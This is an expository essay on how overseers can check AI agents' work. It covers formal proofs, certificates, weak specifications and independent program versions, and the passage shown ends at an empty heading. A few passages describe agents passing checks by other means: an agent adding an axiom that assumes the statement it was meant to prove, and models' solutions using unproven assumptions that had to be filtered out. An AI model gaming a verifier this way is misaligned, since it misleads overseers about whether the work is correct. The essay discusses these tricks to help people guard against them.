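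A checker can also ask the program further questions. Blum and Kannan give an example with graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. If a program reports that graphs G and H are not isomorphic, the checker secretly flips a coin to pick one of them, shuffles the names of its points, and asks the program whether the shuffled graph is isomorphic to G. If G and H are not isomorphic, a correct program always answers yes when the checker picked G and no when it picked H. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled graph gives no clue about which one was picked, so the program has only a 50% chance of giving the answer that matches the pick. Twenty rounds again bring the chance of missing an error below one in a million.

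Ross McConnell, Kurt Mehlhorn and colleagues surveyed a simpler arrangement in *Certifying Algorithms* (2011). A certifying algorithm returns each answer together with a certificate, a piece of evidence that a small separate checker can verify. Take a host who wants to seat guests at two tables so that no two people who have quarrelled share a table. With guests as points and quarrels as lines, the question is whether the graph is bipartite, and both answers have a certificate:

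- **"Yes."** The certificate is a seating plan. The checker goes through the list of quarrels and confirms that each pair sits apart.
- **"No."** The certificate is a ring of quarrels with an odd number of guests, such as Ann with Ben, Ben with Carla, and Carla with Ann. Neighbours in the ring must sit at different tables, and nobody can alternate between two tables around an odd ring. The checker confirms that the ring is odd and that every quarrel in it is on the list.

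Every graph has one certificate or the other, so a correct program can always supply one. The checker needs only a few lines of code, however long and complicated the program is. A bug in LEDA, a library of algorithms that Mehlhorn developed with Stefan Näher, gave Mehlhorn a practical reason to care about certificates. An early version's test of whether a graph can be drawn without crossing lines wrongly answered "no" for some graphs, and it gave users no certificate to check.

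For many yes-or-no problems, only one of the answers is known to have a short certificate, meaning evidence that lets a computer check the answer quickly. The logic problem 3-SAT asks whether some way of setting n variables to true or false meets a list of conditions, each involging at most three variables. Settings that meet every condition are a certificate for "yes", and a computer can check them in one pass through the list. Nobody knows of a certificate for "no" that is always short. Programs that solve such problems can write out a proof that no solution exists, but one such proof, from 2016, took up about 200 terabytes. So a timetable that an agent delivers is easy to check against the constraints, but an agent's report that no timetable can satisfy them may not be.

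### What a machine-checked proof settles

The most general certificate is a formal proof. Lean is a programming language in which people or agents write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A small central program, the kernel, checks every step against fixed rules of logic. If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, barring a fault in the kernel, even if the proof is very long or nobody understands it.

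The kernel cannot check whether the formal theorem means what its readers think it means, so people still have to read the theorem statement and every definition it depends on. They also have to look at the axioms the proof uses, which Lean lists on request. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms. Any other axiom needs an explanation, because an agent could assume the statement it was supposed to prove.

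Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how much reading this can save. The theorem lists all the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. The company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Reading those lines at one per second, day and night, would take a person well over a year.

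Someone who wants to rely on the result must instead read the definitions of a finite simple group and of everything on the list, which has 18 infinite families and 26 exceptional groups. This still takes a lot of careful work. If the definition of one family accidentally covered every finite simple group, the kernel would accept a proof that the list is complete, but the theorem would be useless.

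The project also found errors in the human proof. Most were trivial, but 34 deviations from the published record were serious enough to need resolving. The most substantial concerned a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report that they found an issue in a published argument for the theorem and used a different route. Mathematicians had relied on this literature for decades, so this is good evidence that step-by-step machine checking finds mistakes that expert readers miss.

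The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 shows how a formal theorem can differ from the one in the accompanying paper. The hypothesis was that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes a faster algorithm from OpenAI in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Its exponent grows like n·log log n/√log n, which eventually falls below cn for any such c.

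The Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than the paper. The two differ by one factor of log log n in the exponent, according to *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026). Either bound refutes the hypothesis, but a reader told only that Lean had confirmed the paper would wrongly assume that it had checked the sharper bound. The matrix multiplication result has a similar mismatch. According to Maier, the paper's theorem allows algorithms to use division and the Lean version does not. This matters little for the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that allowing division does not change it over infinite number systems.

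Popular AI also lists the definitions of the machine and its running time among the things reviewers have to read. These definitions are easy to overlook. On an imaginary computer that multiplies numbers of any length in a single step, some enormous searches finish quickly, so we could learn nothing about real computers from a theorem about that one.

An answer is easier to check when the part that people must read is separate from the rest. Maier describes a tool called Comparator that takes a theorem statement in its own file and checks that a proof establishes exactly that statement and uses only the three standard axioms. The file for the matrix result is short and readable. An overseer can ask any agent that delivers a formal proof to use the same arrangement.

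A proof can be checked without being understood. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a separate refutation that is also formalised in Lean, is labelled "Human understanding: some parts". Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs for human readers. Understanding matters to mathematicians who want to build on the idea, but someone who only needs to know whether the hypothesis is false doesn't need it. AI-generated mathematics still needs careful readers when there is no formal proof. In October 2026, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts that it had not formalised, after a sign error was found.

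### Code that comes with a proof

A computer can check a proof about a program in the same way. *AlgoVeri* (2026) describes a verified program as an implementation, a specification and a proof. The specification consists of preconditions, which every valid input meets, and postconditions, which the output must meet. In Lean, the agent writes out the steps of the proof. In two other systems, Dafny and Verus, it adds hints to the code, and an automatic solver completes the proof.

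The most important kind of hint is a loop invariant, a condition that is true before a loop starts and remains true after every pass. For a program that adds up a list, the invariant is that the running total equals the sum of the items read so far. When the loop ends, the program has read every item, so the total is the sum of the whole list. Unlike tests, which cover only the lists that somebody tried, this argument applies to lists of every length.

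Research groups have measured how well AI models write code with a proof that it is correct, and the results have changed quickly. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave nine models formal specifications, mostly for single functions, and asked for code with a proof. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) used 1,006 programming competition problems, which models had to solve in the language Rust with proofs for Verus, and tested each part of the job separately. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (October 2026), Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues returned to that benchmark with their company's own tool, which translates Rust programs into Lean.

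| Study and model | Given | To write | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, at least one of nine models | specification | code and proof | 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus, 27% in Lean |
| Xie and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | description | code | 97.5% |
| Xie and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | description | specification | 57.2% |
| Xie and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | specification and code | proof | 13.8% |
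| Xie and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | description | all three | 6.8% |
| Serbanuta and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 | specification and code | proof | 100% |

The jump from 13.8% to 100% overstates how much the models improved, because the conditions differed. GPT-5.5 had one attempt at a Verus proof, while Claude Opus 5.5 wrote Lean proofs, could experiment freely and could submit each one up to 40 times. But Lean accepted 71% of the 1,325 proofs on the first submission, and none needed more than seven submissions. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. For short programs with a good specification, writing the proof is no longer much of an obstacle.

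This makes the specification the weak point, and most benchmarks do not test it. *P³* (2026) compares eight benchmarks for verified code, and six of them give the model a finished specification. High scores on those six show that a model can meet a formal requirement, but not that it can turn what a user wants into one.

### Specifications that a useless program satisfies

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a program should return the largest number in a non-empty list, but the postcondition requires only that the result be at least 0. A program that always returns 0 meets this postcondition, so the verifier accepts it with a complete and valid proof, even though the right answer for [5, 3, 7] is 7. The postcondition also excludes some right answers, since the largest number in [−5, −3] is −3.

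The obvious repairs are not enough on their own:

| Postcondition | Useless program that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| The result is at least 0 | Always return 0 |
| The result is at least as large as every element | Always return the largest number the computer can store |
| The result is an element of the list | Return the first element |
| The result is an element of the list and at least as large as every element | None, because only the maximum qualifies |

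A bad precondition can do even more damage. If it limits the specification to lists with fewer than zero elements, every program satisfies the specification, because no such lists exist.

A specification can also be missing. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier system for generating verified code, using Claude Opus 4.7. On a standard set of short Python tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 5.3% of the accepted programs had any postcondition. For the rest, Dafny proved properties such as that the program eventually stops, but nothing general about its result. An overseer told that 99.1% of the programs were "verified" would probably assume that Dafny had proved much more.

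Vempaty and colleagues' own system rejects any program whose postcondition does not refer to a separately written specification, but 11.5% of its fully verified programs still failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. Poor specifications, errors in the translation to Rust, and errors in the tests could all have contributed, and the figures do not separate them. VeriContest's additional checks test the specifications more directly. Of 1,316 programs that were verified and passed the hidden tests, only 40.7% also passed these checks, so many correct programs had a specification that was wrong or too weak.

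Other studies have found the same problem at lower rates. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successful solutions and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated from one formal language to another. Translation seems to have improved since 2025. Serbanuta and colleagues found no wrong or weakened specification among the 1,007 they translated, but they could test only 658 of them automatically. For nearly all the rest, they relied on reviews by an AI agent, some of which covered only samples.

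Human experts miss weak specifications too. Xie and colleagues had experts review every specification in VeriContest, then tested the postconditions on deliberately wrong outputs and found 60 that were incomplete. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if it is absent. The reviewed postcondition accepted [−9, −8], which makes no sense as a pair of positions. People rarely think to exclude answers that no sensible programmer would give, but a faulty program may well produce them.

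An agent that sees the code before writing its specification can also copy the code's errors into the specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements? (2026)* describes an experiment in which models wrote specifications for incorrect programs, guided by the requirement in ordinary language. Only about a quarter of the programs received a specification that was faithful to the requirement. Most of the unfaithful specifications did no harm, because the program then failed verification. When an incorrect program did pass, the specification had more often copied the program's error than been too weak to catch it. If the error was copied, the proof shows only that the program matches a specification with the same error.

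It therefore seems wise for an agent to write the specification from the description alone, before it has seen any code. The overseer should then test the specification on a few known right answers and, more importantly, on wrong ones. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), such tests exposed bad postconditions from Claude Opus 4.5 that the verifier had accepted along with the code. The overseer must also check that the agent has not bypassed the verifier. Verification languages include commands for assuming a fact without proof, which are useful in unfinished work, and Bursuc and colleagues had to filter these out of the models' solutions.

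Reading a specification can take a lot of work. The longest specification in VeriContest has 220 lines, compared with 334 for the longest program. The main reduction in reading comes from the proofs, which can be as long as 1,769 lines and which nobody needs to read.

### Work that has no such check

Programming competitions are a favourable case because each problem comes with a precise statement of what counts as correct. Xie and colleagues also left out problems that need decimal arithmetic with rounding, which Verus does not support but most scientific and statistical code depends on. Larger software also involves databases, networks and users, and a proof about that software holds only if its assumptions about all of them are correct.

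Usually only some steps in a data analysis are easy to check. Suppose an agent fits a straight line to data by the standard method of least squares. The overseer can add up the gaps between the data and the line, then add them up again after multiplying each gap by its x value. If both sums are zero, the agent fitted the line correctly. No calculation of this kind shows that a straight line was a sensible choice, or that the records the agent deleted as duplicates really were duplicates.

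In a document search, as in 3-SAT, confirming a find is easier than confirming that nothing was missed. Suppose an agent lists 412 of 90,000 insurance claims as mentioning water damage. The overseer can check those 412 quickly. To confirm that the agent missed none, someone must go through the other 89,588 or settle for an estimate from a random sample.

Long simulations, such as those of traffic or climate, rarely have a short certificate for their final result. Cryptographers have developed proofs that a computer ran a particular program faithfully, but these don't show that it was the right program. People often cannot write down in advance what would make a summary, a design or a recommendation correct, which leaves no defined claim to prove.

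When a calculation has a definite right answer but no easy check, the overseer can have a separately written program repeat it. This takes about as much work as producing the answer did, and it won't catch a mistake that both programs make.

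## Does agreement between independent versions show that they are right?

In 1981, Martin Davis and Elaine Weyuker introduced the term pseudo-oracle for a separately written program that a tester uses to check another. The tester runs both programs on the same inputs and investigates any difference between the outputs. For example, an agent might write a program that calculates monthly loan payments from a formula. A second program might simulate the loan month by month and search for the payment that brings the debt to zero. For $100,000 over 30 years at 5% a year, the first program gives $536.82 and the second gives $534.59. The tester can see that something is wrong without knowing the right payment. The amounts differ because the formula is for payments made at the end of each month, while the simulation has the borrower pay at the start.

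If the lender collects at the start of the month but both programs had been written for collection at the end, their outputs would have matched and both would have been wrong. So the value of agreement depends on how often separately written programs contain the same mistake.

### Voting and comparing

The idea of comparing independent versions is older than electronic computers. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) credits Charles Babbage as probably the first to recommend using two computers, which then meant two people doing calculations.

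In the late 1970s, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. All the versions run on every input, and the system uses the output that the majority produces. With three versions, the output is right even if one fails. Engineers already used majority voting for hardware, where identical parts tend to break at different times. But as Avizienis points out, copying a program also copies its hidden faults, so software needs versions that differ.

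Voting keeps a system running when a version fails. People can also compare the outputs and treat disagreement as an alarm. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) gives two examples. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected and the crew followed backup procedures. Railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden, turned red if two programs disagreed.

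An overseer with time to investigate usually does better to compare the versions' outputs than to take a majority vote. If two of three versions share a fault, they outvote the one that is right, and the overseer doesn't learn that the versions disagreed. A comparison would reveal the disagreement. It misses an error only when every version gives the same wrong output, which is more likely when there are few possible outputs. Two wrong yes-or-no answers always match, but two programs that miscalculate a price will usually produce different wrong prices unless they made the same mistake.

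By the 1980s, some engineers wanted to test programs on huge numbers of cases by counting the output as correct wherever two versions agreed. They argued that two programs were unlikely to contain the same fault. Two experiments had already used this method, so they could not have detected a shared error. Someone even suggested that hobbyists could supply the versions by mail order, since voting would make up for their mistakes.

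These arguments relied on the assumption that separately written versions fail independently, meaning that one version's failure on an input doesn't change the probability that another will fail on it. If two versions each fail on 1 input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on only 1 in a million.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption with 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a Pascal program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program received up to 100 radar points, evaluated 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it. They told the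 students not to discuss the work and answered questions only by email, to avoid dropping hints in conversation.

The students received 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs, and could make up further tests. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 randomly generated cases. Each program got a different set, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million new cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, the reference, which had already been through several million tests. A version failed a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from the reference program's. They estimated that a real system would take about twenty years to encounter a million such cases.

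The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the average failure rate was about 0.07%, and the worst program failed on just under 1% of the cases.

To work out how many coincident failures to expect, let pᵢ be the failure rate of version i. If failures are independent, the chance that no version fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

If the 27 versions fail independently, each with its own probability pᵢ, the chance P₀ that none fails is the product of the factors (1 − pᵢ). The chance P₁ that exactly one fails is the sum of 27 terms, each of which is P₀ with one version's factor (1 − pᵢ) replaced by pᵢ. Two or more versions fail together with probability 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the observed failure rates, this predicts about 126 coincident failures in a million cases. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, about ten times as many and about 100 standard deviations above the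 prediction. On two inputs, eight of the 27 versions failed at once.

The total hides large differences between pairs of versions. Knight and Leveson published the number of coincident failures for every pair with one version from each university, and a few of these show how differently a second program can perform as a check:

| Version to check | Its failures | Second version | Coincident failures expected if independent | Coincident failures observed |
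|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 323 | 20 | 0.3 | 323 |
| 7 | 71 | 12 | 0.03 | 71 |
| 6 | 1,149 | 22 | 11 | 15 |

Version 20 was wrong every time version 8 was wrong, although the programmers studied on opposite sides of the United States. Comparing the two would have exposed an error in version 8 only when their wrong outputs differed. Version 22 was the least reliable, with 9,656 failures, but it was right on all but 15 of the inputs that version 6 got wrong. It would have been an excellent check on version 6, although its own faults would have caused many false alarms. A program's reliability is therefore a poor guide to how useful it is for checking another program.

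Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved two or more versions. One shared fault was in the check for whether three points lie on a straight line. Several programmers checked only whether the angle at one of the points was zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. This caused 37 failures in one version and 231 in another, which failed every time the first one did. By contrast, one of the unshared faults was a simple slip in which a programmer typed `y[i]` instead of `y[j]`, causing 1,297 failures.

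The shared faults were generally more obscure than the unshared ones, and they often came from misunderstanding geometry or how computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may catch individual slips more easily than shared misconceptions. If this hypothesis is right, the faults left in well-tested programs are the ones that different programmers are most likely to share, so comparing those programs may not reveal them.

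### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticised the experiment for several years. They said the programming was casual, the tests were inadequate, the problem was too small and the programmers were students. They argued that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted.

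In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. The 200 cases were only an admission test, run after the students had tested their own programs. The critics' experiments had also used students and programs that were small by industrial standards. One participant with over ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose failures coincided with those of a program by a student with no such experience. A NASA-led group that included Kelly tested 20 versions of another program and reached the same conclusion about independence.

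Knight and Leveson concluded only that the independence assumption was false for their problem, and they allowed that other problems might be different. Their defence of this narrow claim is convincing. The critics had counted identical faults, which does not test for independence, since different faults can make two versions fail on the same input. Many of the coincident failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment came from faults that looked unrelated and were sometimes in quite different parts of the programs.

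Joseph also objected that Knight and Leveson counted a three-version system as having failed whenever two versions failed, even if the two wrong outputs were different. They replied that a system that can't produce an answer when it needs one has also failed, which is reasonable for missile defence. But the objection matters more when an overseer compares outputs than when the system votes on them, because an overseer who sees two different wrong answers at least knows that there is a problem. The number of coincident failures is therefore an upper limit on the number of errors that a comparison misses.

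### Why programs fail together

Even programmers who never communicate should be expected to write programs that fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved this with a short argument:

1. Imagine all the programs that programmers might write from a specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of these programs that fail on x. This measures how difficult the input is.
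2. Pick two programs at random, without letting the first choice affect the second. Both fail on x with probability θ(x)².
3. Now pick the input at random too. One program fails with probability p, the average of θ(x) over all inputs, written E[θ]. Both programs fail with probability E[θ²], the average of θ(x)².
4. The variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, is defined as E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Therefore E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ).

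If p is the average probability that a program fails on an input, two programs that failed independently would both fail with probability p². The actual probability is p² plus the variance in difficulty across inputs. A variance is never negative, so on average two programs fail together at least as often as independence predicts. The two probabilities are equal only if every input is equally difficult, which is rarely true of a real task. This holds even if the programmers never influence each other, because one program's failure suggests that the input is hard, which makes the other program more likely to fail too.

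Suppose that p is 0.01, so each program fails on 1% of inputs. The value of a second program then depends entirely on how the difficulty is spread:

| Difficulty of the inputs | Both fail | Share of one program's failures that the other shares | Share of agreed outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.01 for every input | 0.01² = 0.0001 | 1% | 0.01% |
| θ = 0.5 for 2% of inputs, 0 for the rest | 0.02 × 0.5² = 0.005 | 50% | 0.5% |
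| θ = 1 for 1% of inputs, 0 for the rest | 0.01 × 1² = 0.01 | 100% | 1% |

The last column assumes the worst case, in which two failing programs always give the same wrong output. Without comparison, an output is wrong 1% of the time. If all inputs are equally difficult, agreement reduces this risk a hundredfold. If half of all programmers make a mistake on the hard inputs, agreement only halves the risk, and if all of them do, it makes no difference.

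In that last case, the two programs agree on every input. A tester who sees a million matching outputs cannot tell from them alone whether both programs are always right or share every error. Perfect agreement can therefore be misleading, especially if the tester had reason to expect some mistakes.

Adding programs helps a comparison more reliably than it helps a vote. On an input with θ = 0.6, one program is wrong 60% of the time, and the majority of three is wrong 64.8% of the time. As the number of programs grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong. But all three programs are wrong only 0.6³, or 21.6%, of the time, so a comparison would show a disagreement in most cases. An extra program never makes a comparison miss more errors, although it creates more disagreements to investigate.

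Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how far the independence assumption could mislead engineers. In one of their invented but plausible examples, programs fail on 2 inputs in 10,000 on average, and the aim is a voting system that fails on fewer than one in a billion inputs. Five versions would be enough if they failed independently, but it would take seventeen with the variation in difficulty between inputs that Eckhardt and Lee assumed.

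The theory doesn't tell an overseer how much to trust a particular pair of programs. Estimating θ(x) requires many programs for the same task, which people collect only in experiments. Coincident failures are also hard to measure directly when they are very rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need.

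### Choosing programs that fail differently

Eckhardt and Lee's model treats both programs as products of the same process. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller let the processes differ. If θ_A(x) is the share of programs that fail on x when people use method A, and θ_B(x) is the same for method B, then one program of each kind fail together with probability

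E[θ_A θ_B] = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, two programs written by different methods may fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. For example, suppose method A has θ_A = 0.5 on 2% of inputs, method B has θ_B = 0.5 on a different 2%, and both values are 0 on all other inputs. Each program still fails 1% of the time on average, but the two never fail together.

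The usual formula for loan payments divides by a quantity that is zero when the interest rate is zero, so a program that uses it will fail on an interest-free loan unless it handles that case separately. A month-by-month simulation handles that loan, but it might round the balance to the nearest cent every month and drift away from the right answer over 30 years, which wouldn't happen with the formula. An overseer who asks for a different method of calculation is more likely to expose both faults than one who just asks for the program again.

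Changing the programming language is a weaker form of variety. It may prevent errors that come from the language itself, but someone who forgets that 180 degrees also makes a straight line can forget it in any language. A detailed specification prevents misunderstandings, but it also leaves fewer ways for programs to differ. Knight and Leveson's critics ran an experiment with a 64-page specification that spelled out many of the algorithms, and Knight and Leveson thought the resulting programs were practically identical in design.

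Using different methods doesn't help if the specification is wrong, because even a version that follows it correctly will do the wrong thing. Some researchers have tried to address this by having people write two specifications separately and comparing them mathematically before anyone writes a program. In another experiment, the programmers worked from three specifications, one in English and two in specialised notations, but one person had written all three. Knight and Leveson considered these independent only in syntax. The same problem arises when an overseer gives a second agent the first agent's summary of the task. The second agent can expose the first agent's misreading only if it starts from the original request.

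### Are several versions better than one good one?

A second version can be useful even if it is not independent of the first. Knight and Leveson's single programs failed on average 0.07% of the time, while three-version systems made from them failed about 0.004% of the time. In the NASA-led study, the average fell from 0.6% to 0.02%. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no controlled experiment in which multiple-version systems were less reliable on average than single ones. But these are averages, and some of Knight and Leveson's three-version systems were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

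Instead of paying for three versions of a program, a buyer could spend the same money on improving one. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, concluded that several versions were more reliable and cost-effective in the long run, especially where failures are expensive. One reason to favour this view is that testers find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each further improvement to a single program takes longer and achieves less.

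Lui Sha came to nearly the opposite conclusion in 2001. According to *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), Sha compared the two options for a project with limited time and money and found that putting everything into one reliable version was almost always better. The two sides disagree about how quickly extra effort improves a single program compared with how much voting among separate versions helps. Nobody has settled this for software in general, and the answer probably depends on how good the single program already is.

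Isolating teams to keep their versions independent can make it more likely that all the versions do the wrong thing. Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 aircraft because keeping the teams apart would have restricted conversation between the programmers and the engineers who designed the rest of the aircraft. Boeing regarded that conversation as an important defence against mistakes in the requirements.

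Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that N versions of a program used to cost about N times as much as one, but language models have greatly reduced the price of each. Overseers can now afford several versions of ordinary software. A person still has to investigate the disagreements between versions, and this is now likely to cost more than producing them. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), have repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents.

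### Checking against other compilers

Comparison has worked particularly well for compilers, the programs that translate source code into processor instructions. In this method, called differential testing, testers generate many inputs, run them through several programs that should do the same job, and investigate any differences in the outputs.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), by Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and colleagues, describes Csmith, a tool that writes random programs in C. Each program performs a series of calculations and prints a single number that depends on the results. The researchers translated the same program with several compilers, ran the translations and compared the numbers. If the numbers differed, at least one compiler had made an error. The hard part was avoiding false alarms, because the rules of C leave the behaviour of some programs undefined,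 and two correct compilers can produce different results for them. Csmith therefore had to generate only programs with one right answer.

Over three years, the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested, including the widely used GCC, sometimes crashed and sometimes produced wrong code without warning. They did not see two unrelated compilers give the same wrong result. This is a much better outcome than Knight and Leveson's, plausibly because compilers with separate histories differ greatly in internal design. But the comparison could not have revealed a mistake common to all the compilers.

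When people trust one program more than the others, they can use it as a reference implementation. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) describes a project at Anthropic in which 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a new C compiler of about 100,000 lines. The agents made good progress while they had hundreds of separate tests, because each could work on a different one. Then they tried to compile the Linux kernel, which is effectively one enormous test. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes.

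Carlini solved this by using GCC as the reference. The test software compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler:

- If the resulting kernel worked, the cause of the trouble was not in the files that the new compiler had handled.
- If it did not work, the test software compiled some of those files with GCC as well, to narrow down the search.

Different agents could then work on different files. This method found files that failed on their own, but some files failed only when paired with certain others, so Carlini also had to search for those pairs. The finished compiler could build a working kernel for three types of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most standard collections.

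The reference helped here by showing the agents where to look for a fault, but it was a less thorough check of the finished product. A kernel can start up even if the compiler has mistranslated code that rarely runs. A working kernel is also weak evidence of qualities other than correctness. The new compiler's output ran less efficiently than GCC's did with all of GCC's optimisations switched off, and new features frequently broke old ones. Carlini warns that it is easy to see tests pass and assume that the job is done, "when this is rarely the case".

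GCC could act as the reference because it already did the job Carlini wanted the agents to do. An overseer who commissions something new usually has to commission a second version to compare it with, and the same AI model may write both.

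## Do AI agents make independent mistakes?

Programs written by different AI agents may not fail independently, because developers train language models on much of the same text and several agents may run the same model.

### The 1986 experiment, repeated with agents

Ron and colleagues gave AI agents the same missile-defence specification that Knight and Leveson had given their students. They used five agent systems, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which ran 23 language models between them. They asked every model for one program each in Python, Rust and Pascal, which made 69 combinations of agent, model and language. As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 random cases to enter the experiment, and 48 did. Of the other 21 combinations, 12 never produced the required program, five produced one that crashed immediately, and four produced one that gave a wrong output.

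The researchers then ran the 48 programs on a million random cases and compared their outputs with a reference program's. Twenty-seven programs never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with the roughly 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

That is 3.7 times the prediction, compared with about ten times for the students, but the worst program makes the agents' failures look more independent than they were. It failed on 1% of cases, so it would often fail alongside others by chance. The published totals imply that these chance overlaps make up about 85 of the 115 predicted coincident failures. Without that program, the prediction would fall to about 30, and the observed number would hardly change.

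The results for each language also point to a strong common cause:

| Programs compared | Coincident failures expected if independent | Coincident failures observed |
|---|---|---|
| All 48 | 115 | 429 |
| 18 in Python | 24 | 419 |
| 17 in Rust | 5 | 419 |
| 13 in Pascal | 3 | 419 |

Using different agent systems did not make the failures independent either. Ron and colleagues could compare 158 pairs of programs from different systems in which both programs failed at least once. In 87 of these pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

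### A circle that is too large

Most of these coincident failures came from one mistake in geometry. The program has to decide whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It should do this by finding the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many of the agents' programs found the circle that passes through all three. The two circles are the same if the triangle formed by the points has no angle larger than 90 degrees, but the second can be much larger if the triangle is nearly flat.

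Take the points (0,0), (10,0) and (5,1). The first two are 10 apart, so any circle containing both must have a radius of at least 5. A circle of radius 5 centred on (5,0) also contains the third point, which is only 1 away from the centre. The correct radius is 5. The circle that passes through all three points is centred on (5,−12) and has a radius of 13. If the allowed radius is 6, a correct program reports that the points fit, and a faulty one that uses the larger circle reports that they don't.

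The mistake is easy to miss in testing because it makes no difference for many triangles. For the others, it matters only if the allowed radius lies between the two values.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the failures to weaknesses in the specification. This better explains another fault they found, in which programs using Gemini 3.1 Pro measured an angle differently from the reference program. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they can give different answers when the angle is very close to the limit and the program allows for rounding. The specification didn't say which method to use, so it is debatable whether those programs were wrong. The circle question, by contrast, is difficult but not ambiguous, because three points either fit inside a circle of a given size or they don't.

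### How much did voting help?

Ron and colleagues conclude that N-version programming with agents is useful despite the shared failures. They formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and combined each group's outputs by vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 11,844 groups never failed.

Both results make voting look more effective than it was. The worst program produced 56% of the single-program failures. The other 47 programs failed only 173 times on average, so much of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program. A longer entry test would have screened out that program with less work, because the program had about a 12% chance of passing 200 random cases but almost no chance of passing 1,000.

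The number of groups that never failed also overstates how much voting helped. If at least two of the three programs never fail, the majority is always right. Of the groups that never failed, 10,296 (87%) contain at least two of the 27 failure-free programs. Only the other 1,548 achieved a perfect result by combining programs that failed on different inputs.

A group's vote was wrong whenever at least two of its members shared the circle mistake. Ron and colleagues don't report how many programs had exactly this failure pattern, but their totals are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs. In that case, 5,406 groups would contain at least two of those 18, which would account for nearly all of the 5,452 groups that failed.

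An overseer who looked for disagreement instead of accepting the majority answer would have done much better. All three programs shared the mistake in only 816 groups, or 5% of all groups. In another 4,590 groups, two faulty programs outvoted a correct one, so comparing their answers would have revealed the conflict.

On this task, choosing the right agent would have worked better than either method. All 11 Codex programs that entered the experiment had no failures, although an overseer could not have known this beforehand. The experiment covers only one specification, with one program per combination. The specification dates from the 1980s, so the models may have seen it, or programs written for it, in training.

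### More problems and more voting

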